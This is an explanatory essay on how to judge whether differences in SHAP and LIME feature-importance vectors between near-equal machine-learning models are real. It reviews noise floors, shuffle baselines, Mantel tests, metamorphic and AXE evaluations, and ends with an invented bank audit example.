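Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, created 81 artificial datasets and kept the ten best models for each, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP score. The gap between a feature's highest and lowest rank averaged about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Some features moved much further. In one dataset, one feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another.

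Because the data were artificial, Wang and colleagues could also check the rankings against the true importance of each feature. Across datasets, agreement between the ten models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well the rankings matched the truth, while agreement between the models' predictions correlated at only 0.09. Some of this contrast is unavoidable, since rankings that are all close to the truth must also be close to one another. The contrast still shows that importance vectors can carry information about the data that comparing outputs would miss. If two equally good models have very different importance vectors, that is a reason to doubt that either vector describes the world correctly, even when the models' outputs agree.

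Of the data properties, correlation between features was most strongly associated with incorrect importance rankings. More data helps in some cases. Poiret and colleagues found that the SHAP vectors of near-equal models grew more alike as the training sample grew, and varied widely below 128 examples. But when two features always have the same value, no amount of data can show which one matters.

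### Separating the model, the explainer and the inputs

So far the distances have mostly come from the models themselves. Random sampling in the explainer, or a change in the inputs it explains, can also produce a distance even when the model is the same.

Bensmail used 20 refits of a published biomarker model, rebuilt from Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow, to separate the effect of the models from the effect of the inputs. The model uses the activity of 22,835 genes, measured in 915 samples, to predict whether a tumour will resist radiation. Any two refits, each explained on its own held-out patients, shared only about nine of their top 50 genes. Averaging the 20 importance vectors gave a new top 50. The closest refit had 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and none of them was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

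Because the held-out groups overlapped, Bensmail could vary the patients and the models one at a time, using 40 patients in every comparison:

| What differed | Average Jaccard similarity of the top 50 genes | Genes in common (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patients | 0.887 | 47 |
| Only the model | 0.108 | 10 |
| Both | 0.099 | 9 |

Nearly all the disagreement came from the models. The first row also shows that 40 patients were enough for a stable list. But all the patients came from the same collection of tumours, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lists would change at another hospital or with a different mix of outcomes.

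These refits also may not have behaved alike. Their AUC ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, a much wider spread than among the tumour classifiers, so some of the distance between their vectors probably reflects real differences in output. Bensmail repeated the analysis on a separately processed version of the data and found almost the same low overlap, so an error in the reconstruction is unlikely to be the cause.

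*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* provides the most detailed recent measurements of the explainer's randomness. The researchers trained five kinds of model on four datasets. They first varied the training seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept one trained model and varied the seed that selects the background data. Retraining the model usually changed the SHAP vectors more than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets (392 and 988 rows), but rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two large ones (about 45,000 rows each). A plausible reason is that models trained on plenty of data vary less when retrained, while the explainer still uses only 100 background rows.

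Rerunning the explainer on the same model can change the feature importances substantially. For one applicant whom a network rated a bad credit risk with 94% probability, the feature "number of existing credits" ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th of 16 across five runs. In a heart-disease dataset with 278 features, the explainer kept only ten features per patient, and two runs on the same patient and model shared about half of those ten. Rankings were not reliably more stable for confident predictions, and on the loan dataset Give Me Some Credit they sometimes varied more than those for uncertain predictions.

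A larger background sample reduces this noise, as Yuan and colleagues found, but doesn't always remove it. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, two runs for the same network and applicant gave different top three features in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600.

Explainer noise also depends on the type of model and explainer. SHAP scores for Bensmail's logistic regressions are exact and don't vary between runs, while LIME samples at random. Pairs of models from the same end of the penalty range shared 46 to 48 of their top 50 genes with SHAP, but only 31 to 39 with LIME. Sampling may not account for the whole gap, because the two methods explain different outputs, but the LIME distances clearly reflect more than differences between the models.

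When the noise is independent between runs and averages out to zero, one can estimate its contribution. The expected squared Euclidean distance between the measured vectors of models *A* and *B* is

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat a - \hat b\|^2 = \|a-b\|^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2$$

where *a* and *b* are the vectors that unlimited sampling would give, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the total variances of the noise. Two runs on model *A* alone have an expected squared distance of $2\sigma_A^2$. Suppose repeated runs on either model are typically 0.3 apart, and runs on different models are 0.5 apart. The distance due to the models is then about √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4. This subtraction doesn't work for rankings or top-*k* lists, where near-ties magnify small amounts of noise.

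A distance that remains after this correction may still come from duplicate features or from the choice of output. A metamorphic test changes the inputs in a controlled way and compares how the two models respond, which can show whether they differ in their sensitivity to a feature.

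## Checks that show whether a comparison can be trusted

Metamorphic tests are one of several checks on a comparison of importance vectors. The checks that can end a comparison early are listed first below. For example, if the importance vectors of two models differ no more than those from two explanations of the same model, there is no difference to examine in the later checks.

### Measure the noise floor

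The noise floor is the distance between importance vectors when nothing that matters about the model has changed. Explaining one model several times shows how much distance comes from the explainer alone. Retraining the model with new random seeds and explaining each version adds the randomness of training. In both cases, a reasonable floor is the value that 95% of the distances between repeats stay below. The average would be too low because many of the distances exceed it.

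If two models' importance vectors are closer together than vectors from repeated runs of the explainer on one model, the distance is no evidence that the models differ. If the distance is larger than that but smaller than the distance between two training runs of the same recipe, the models probably differ, but retraining alone could explain the difference. A bank that finds such a distance between a tree ensemble and a neural network can't attribute it to the type of model.

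Fixing the seeds may not remove all the randomness. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, one seed controlled the choice of background data, but the seed for sampling feature subsets had no effect in some settings. Running the explainer twice with the same seeds would reveal any remaining randomness, because the two vectors should be identical. The measurement can also be slow. One configuration with 9,000 loan applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so a smaller probe set may be necessary for both the floor and the comparison.

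The probe set has to stay the same across the repeats. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found that the order was unstable between training seeds for 37% of feature pairs when each seed had its own split into training and test data, and for 23% when all the models shared one split. The paper attributes the gap to the changing test data, but the training data changed too and may have contributed.

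Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured both retraining noise and differences between models. They trained six models 20 times each to predict from 47 features whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by truck and ship. They explained each run with SHAP and compared the top five features across all 190 pairs of runs of the same model. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.80 for a gradient-boosting model but 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Between different models it averaged 0.44, or about three shared features out of five.

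The 0.44 comes from comparing rankings averaged over 20 runs, while the 0.38 comes from comparing single runs, each with its own data split. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the remaining differences between models are more likely to be real than a direct comparison of the two figures suggests. A fairer baseline for the noise would come from splitting each model's 20 runs into two halves, averaging the rankings in each half and comparing the two averages.

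### Compare with chance

A similarity score also needs a lower reference point, the value that unrelated models would get. One can estimate it by keeping one model's vector fixed and shuffling the feature labels on the other, so that the importance score for income might be assigned to account age. Repeating this thousands of times gives the similarities that arise when the importance scores stay the same size but are assigned to random features. If each vector joins the importance scores from several probe inputs, each shuffle must reorder the features in the same way for every input.

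*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffling in a similar way to compare networks' internal representations. It rescales each similarity so that the highest value likely to arise by chance becomes zero and the maximum stays the same. Suppose only 5% of shuffles give two unsigned importance vectors a cosine similarity above 0.85. On this scale, a measured similarity of 0.88 becomes (0.88 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85) = 0.2, which shows how little it exceeds the chance level.

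If the measured similarity is within the range produced by shuffling, there is no basis for calling the models similar. But models can easily exceed that range. In the freight data, two random lists of five features would have an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.06, far below the 0.44 between models. The correlations between the models' full rankings were 0.83 to 0.98, but Balfaqih and Arief explain that this is because all the models give most of the 47 features very little importance. Shuffling only the features that are important in at least one model gives a stricter test.

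Another option is to build the reference range by comparing unrelated models. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) does this with every pair among 50 random networks. For importance vectors, one could train models on the real inputs with shuffled outcomes. This preserves the correlations between features, which shuffling the feature labels on an importance vector would destroy.

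Shuffled labels make a better baseline than random vectors from a formula because they keep the actual scores. For Euclidean distance, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses random vectors whose scores always add up to 0.4, whatever the applicant's total. If an applicant's scores add up to only 0.05, two runs could disagree completely about which features matter and still be closer together than the random vectors are.

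### Test whether distance predicts disagreement

If importance distance shows which models behave alike, pairs that are further apart should disagree more often on inputs outside the probe set. Testing this requires fresh inputs from the same source as the training data and at least one shifted set, such as people who applied during a recession. It doesn't require the true outcomes, because the test only compares the models' predictions with each other.

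*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures of similarity between networks' representations, has one test based on the difference in two models' accuracy and another based on their predictions for individual inputs. Comparing individual predictions is a more informative measure of disagreement, because models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

Ten models form 45 pairs, but the 45 distances aren't independent. If one model has an unusual importance vector, all nine of its distances are large, and an ordinary significance test would treat them as nine separate pieces of evidence. The Mantel test, which Mantel introduced in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time, shuffles whole models instead:

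1. Make one table of the importance distances between all pairs of models and another of their disagreement rates.
2. Compute the correlation between the two tables.
3. Shuffle the models' names in one table, so that each model's distances move together, and compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

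A low p-value shows only that some association exists. A correlation of 0.3 can be statistically significant but explains just 9% of the variation in disagreement, which is too little to choose a replacement for a particular model.

The test also assumes that the models are interchangeable before anyone looks at the results, which is false when they come in families. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) show the effect of a similar problem in spatial data. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map, as rainfall and soil type might. The false-positive rate should have been 5%. With 50 sites and the strongest spatial pattern, it was 25% to 40%, and with 200 sites it was up to 55%. Shuffling the sites destroys the smooth pattern, so the shuffled correlations vary less than correlations between unrelated variables that are both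 smooth.

Importance distance can correlate with disagreement across a mix of model families even if it carries no information about the models within each family. In Thackshanaramana's study of 24 datasets, models of the same type had strongly correlated SHAP rankings, while the rankings of trees and linear models agreed much less. Even when two models gave the same prediction, the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. If tree ensembles also tend to share mistakes, the differences between families will be enough to produce the correlation.

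The partial Mantel test, which is meant to adjust for a third set of distances, doesn't solve this problem. Guillot and Rousset found that its error rate stayed close to that of the simple test. A better approach is to shuffle names only within families. If the association is significant under ordinary shuffling but not when shuffling within families, the model type may explain it. This approach still requires the members of a family to be interchangeable, and Bensmail's logistic regressions aren't, because their importances change gradually with the penalty.

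*A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) points out that the Mantel test measures correlation between distances, which is narrower than dependence. Importances and behaviour can therefore be related even when a comparison fails the test. Suppose three models have signed importance scores for income of −1, 0 and 1 and approve 50%, 40% and 50% of applicants. The score determines the approval rate, yet the two models furthest apart in importance have the same rate.

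### Change inputs and compare responses

When two models have different importance vectors, one can change the values of the features on which the vectors differ and see whether the models respond differently. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) developed a systematic version of this check in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where it helps check programs whose correct output nobody knows.

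Spieker and colleagues used a dataset of Californian house prices (20,640 rows, 8 features) and one of red wine quality ratings (1,599 rows, 11 features). For each, they trained 85 models from six families, ranging from linear models to neural networks. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the lowest, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then explained the models' predictions for 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME, shifted individual features by a fixed amount, and checked five expectations. The table shows how often each expectation failed.

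| Expectation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If their top features differ, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
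| Shifting a feature with a score near zero changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the output in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The second row is reassuring because two models had the same top feature in 88% to 100% of cases, and in those cases their outputs usually moved in the same direction. The test doesn't measure the size of the movement, so the outputs may have moved by different amounts.

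The third row is more troubling because it covers the cases where importance vectors should help to distinguish models. Passing requires two correct comparisons, one for each model. If both were coin tosses, they would both be correct 25% of the time, so chance would produce a 75% failure rate. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations of near-equal models often come from the explainer, not the models.

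That conclusion may be too strong, because the third expectation can fail even if both explanations are correct. Suppose shifting income moves model A's output by 3 and model B's by 1, while shifting debt moves A's by 2 and B's by 1.5. Correct explanations should then rank income first for A and debt first for B. But A is more sensitive than B to both features, so the test fails if it compares the two models' responses to each feature. A fairer test would compare the ratio of each model's response to income to its response to debt, which is 1.5 for A and 0.67 for B. For linear models with exact SHAP scores from the same background data, this test always passes when the top features differ.

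The other expectations have a similar problem. In a linear model, for example, an applicant with an average income gets a SHAP score of zero for income, however strongly the model responds to income. Shifting that income would change the output, which would count as a failure in the fourth row even though the SHAP score is exact. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a failure doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong. An auditor can still conclude from it that the importance score was a poor guide to how the model responds to that change.

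LIME gave nearly all the models the same top feature. Two housing models had different top features in only 3% of cases with LIME, compared with 10% with SHAP. For wine, the shares were practically zero with LIME and 12% with SHAP. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may hide differences between the models by fitting a simple linear model to each. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, so agreement between LIME vectors is weak evidence that models are alike.

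The design limits how widely these results apply:

- All 16 housing models were boosted trees, and all 27 wine models were boosted trees or forests, so the tests never compared a tree ensemble with a neural network or a linear model.
- The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so a small shift may change nothing and a slightly larger one may change a lot. The researchers chose the size of the shift from preliminary experiments and didn't test a full range.
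- Shifting one feature alone can create unrealistic inputs, especially for wine, whose chemical properties are correlated.
- The study covers only 50 inputs per dataset and two fairly simple prediction tasks.

Another way to change inputs is to remove features. In the freight study, replacing each model's top five SHAP features with their average values changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. The gap was similar when Balfaqih and Arief replaced the features with values from other shipments. They conclude that the models rely on different features, but the test shows only that each model's top features matter to that model. Those features might matter just as much to the other models. Removing model A's top features from model B's inputs would test this. If B's predictions change as much as they do when B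 loses its own top features, the difference between the two models' lists of top features has little practical meaning.

### Test explanations on real inputs only

Some models behave normally on real data but differently on the artificial inputs that explainers create. Tests that change inputs can then go wrong in the same way as the explainer. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a method called AXE that avoids artificial inputs. It rests on three principles:

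- The best explanation may differ between inputs, so a quality measure shouldn't always prefer the same one.
- The best explanation may also differ between models, even for the same input.
- The quality score should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs.

Rawal and colleagues call these local contextualisation, model relativism and on-manifold evaluation.

Two linear models with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) illustrate the second principle, because rankings can't distinguish them. Some benchmarks treat a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation and grade other explanations by how well their ranks and signs match. Rawal and colleagues point out that any explanation with two positive scores, the first larger than the second, then gets full marks for both models. Scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) get the same grade.

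AXE instead asks whether the features that an explanation calls important are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest absolute scores in the explanation of one input.
2. Find the *k* rows in the dataset that are closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's label for the input from the labels that the model gives those rows.
4. Repeat this for every input. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions.

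The published algorithm has no step that excludes an input from its own neighbours. One should be added, because otherwise a test with a single neighbour would nearly always be right.

Suppose a model accepts applicants whose value of $x_1$ is above zero and ignores $x_2$, and the applicants form four equal clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation names $x_1$, the nearest neighbours on $x_1$ all have the same label as the applicant, so the score is close to 1. If it names $x_2$, about half of the nearest neighbours on $x_2$ have the other label, so the score is about 0.5. Shifting $x_1$ slightly would have no effect, because the applicant stays on the same side of zero. A shift large enough to cross zero would change the decision but might produce an unrealistic applicant.

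Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that based their decisions on a protected attribute, race or gender, but caused SHAP or LIME to name a harmless feature instead. The test covered ten such cases across three datasets on credit and crime. AXE scored the correct explanation above the misleading one every time, giving correct explanations at least 0.95 and misleading ones at most 0.77. Two measures based on changing inputs got three and seven of the ten cases wrong.

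This is a good result on an easy version of the problem. The models used only the protected attribute, so this attribute alone was enough to predict their labels. The competing explanations were also written by hand, with one important feature in each. In a real credit model, gender might play a small role among 20 other features, which would make the correct explanation much harder to recognise.

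AXE also can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely correlates with that feature. In the example of the two identical incomes, for both models, naming either income gives the same score. This follows from the third principle and gives AXE the same drawback for an auditor as conditional replacement.

The method also has narrower weaknesses. It ignores the signs of the scores and uses their sizes only to pick the top features, so it can't distinguish (0.51, 0.49) from (0.99, 0.01) either. Its results need a baseline, because if a model accepts 90% of applicants, a majority vote among many neighbours will be right about 90% of the time even if the features are irrelevant. The published version covers only tabular data and yes-or-no outputs.

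AXE evaluates explanations for a single model at a time, but one could adapt it to compare two. If model A's top features predict model B's labels as well as B's own top features do, the difference between the two explanations matters little on real data.

### Plant known differences

The checks so far can't show whether the map would reveal a difference that matters. One can test this by creating models with a known difference and seeing where they fall on the map. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) sets out the logic of such tests for measures that compare networks' internal representations: a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect a model's behaviour, but not to other changes. The measures tested in the paper had different weaknesses, and in some settings all of them appeared to fail.

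*ReSi* creates differences between models by changing their training data. Some groups of models train on data with a shortcut, an extra feature that reveals the correct label in a fixed share of the examples. Other groups train on data in which some labels are random. All the models are then compared on the same test inputs, in which the shortcut is random. A similarity measure passes if, by that measure, models from the same group are closer to one another than to models from other groups.

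For credit models, one could add a column that reveals the outcome for 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of training applicants. Varying this percentage shows how small a difference the map can detect. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and *c* times that feature is added to the output of a model that ignored it. The feature's average absolute SHAP score rises from 0 to about 0.8*c*. If the noise floor is 0.05, the map can reliably detect the change only if *c* is above roughly 0.06.

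The checks should also include deliberate changes that don't affect a model's behaviour, such as reordering a network's neurons or expressing income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. If the map separates these models, its distances partly reflect something other than behaviour. The map can also miss a real change, and the cause may be the probe set rather than the explainer, as with the hidden loan rule.

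Detecting a planted difference is evidence only that the method can detect differences of that kind. The watermark in the IMACS experiment was a strong signal in a few patches of the image. A map that reveals it might still miss a gradual change in how a model combines two features.

### Compare the predictions directly

Comparing models' predictions directly takes far fewer model runs than computing SHAP scores. With the freight study's settings, SHAP runs a model 10,000 times per shipment, or a million times for 100 shipments. A million runs would be enough to predict all 5,964 shipments in the dataset more than 160 times. Importance distance is therefore worth computing only if it reveals something that a direct comparison of predictions would miss.

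Comparing two models' answers directly can be a strong test, as shown by a simple baseline that Godinot and colleagues propose for detecting stolen models. The owner collects inputs that the original model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, because accurate models agree on most inputs by both being right. The researchers call this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after the novel's opening line about happy families being alike and unhappy ones differing.

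Comparing two models on inputs that one of them gets wrong can reveal more disagreement than comparing them on random inputs. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and give different labels for 15% of inputs. When they disagree and the first is right, the second must be wrong, which can happen on at most 10% of inputs. The first model must be wrong in the remaining disagreements, which make up at least 5% of inputs. Since it gets only 10% of inputs wrong, the models disagree on at least half of its mistakes, compared with 15% of random inputs.

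Godinot and colleagues compared the baseline with a version of Zest, which uses LIME weights, and with random inputs. Each method could query the suspect model 100 times. The table shows the share of copies each method detected when it wrongly flagged at most 5% of unrelated models.

| How the copy was made | Zest | Shared mistakes | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to a new dataset | 78% | 100% | 48% |
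| Some weights removed | 86% | 91% | 71% |
| Trained on the original's probabilities | 74% | 78% | 46% |
| Trained on the original's labels | 38% | 46% | 7% |
| Trained on the original's labels, adversarial variant | 29% | 92% | 6% |

The baseline did better than Zest in every row, although the gap was small in the second and third. Both methods detected all the copies in three easier settings, such as unmodified copies. The table shows that a method based on LIME weights can do worse than a much simpler one, but not that the weights are useless, because the limit of 100 queries puts Zest at a disadvantage. Zest normally uses between 1,000 and 128,000. The direct comparison also needs well-chosen inputs, since it did worse than Zest when the inputs were random.

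For a general map of models, one can test whether importance distance improves predictions of how often two models disagree on new inputs. This involves leaving out each model in turn and fitting two rules to pairs of the remaining models. The first rule predicts disagreement on new inputs from disagreement on the probe set, and the second also uses importance distance. Both rules are then used to predict how often the left-out model disagrees with the others. If the second rule is no more accurate, the distance is unnecessary for judging whether models behave alike, though the importance vectors may still help to explain a disagreement.

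### Repeat with other choices

The last check repeats the comparison with a different explainer, probe set and distance, changing one at a time. One can then compare the results by correlating their pairwise distances and counting how many models keep the same nearest neighbour. It's best to choose the alternatives in advance and report all of them, because someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that gives the desired result.

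A conclusion that holds only for some explanation methods, similarity measures or probe sets should be worded more narrowly. In the study by Spieker and colleagues, "all 27 wine models have the same top feature" was practically true with LIME but not with SHAP. In the freight study, "the models largely agree on what matters" fits the correlations between full rankings but not the overlap of the top five features. A conclusion that depends on the probe set may be correct only for borderline applicants.

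Agreement between explainers is more convincing when they work differently. SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial inputs, so both can be wrong about a model that behaves unusually on such inputs. Rawal and colleagues make a related point about measures that score an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output on artificially altered inputs. With squared errors and a particular kind of random alteration, LIME's explanation scores highest by definition, so its high score would not be evidence that it is right.

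### An audit of ten invented models

In this invented example, a bank has four boosted tree ensembles (T1 to T4), three logistic regressions (L1 to L3) and three neural networks (N1 to N3). It uses T1 and wants a backup that makes similar decisions, including in a recession. The bank maps the models by their average absolute SHAP scores for 500 applicants. N2 is closest to T1, at a cosine distance of 0.03, while L1 is at 0.16.

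| Check | Invented result | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 0.01 for rerunning the explainer, 0.04 for retraining T1 | N2 is as close to T1 as a retrained T1 would be, but L1 isn't |
| Chance | 95% of label shuffles give distances above 0.22; all real distances are smaller | The models share more than chance would produce |
| New inputs | Distance and disagreement correlate at 0.58 on fresh applicants and 0.31 on recession applicants | Distance may predict behaviour, but the model families need checking |
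| Changed inputs | For 91% of applicants, L1 responds more than T1 to income relative to payment history | The difference in importance between L1 and T1 is real |
| Planted differences | A copy of T1 that uses postcode is at 0.12; one with a rule for a new loan type is at 0.01 | The map can miss differences on new types of loan |
| Predictions | The average error in predicting disagreement is 1.6 percentage points with or without importance distance | The map adds nothing to a direct comparison |
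| Other choices | N2 stays closest with LIME and with Euclidean distance, but T3 is closest for clear-cut applicants | N2's position depends on the probe set |

For the third check, when the bank shuffles all ten model names, only 10 of 10,000 shuffles give a correlation of 0.58 or more for fresh applicants. Shuffling only within families allows 4! × 3! × 3! = 864 orderings, and 190 of them (22%) give a correlation that high. Most of the correlation could therefore come from differences between families. However, with so few models in each family, the within-family test could also have missed a modest effect.

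The bank then compares the decisions directly:

| Share of decisions that differ from T1's | Fresh applicants | Recession applicants |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | 4% | 14% |
| L1 | 6% | 9% |

The bank can report that L1 relies more on income than T1 does, because the vectors differ by more than the noise floor and the models respond differently when income changes. It shouldn't use the map to choose the backup, because L1 is the better choice for a recession even though it is more than five times as far from T1 on the map as N2 is.
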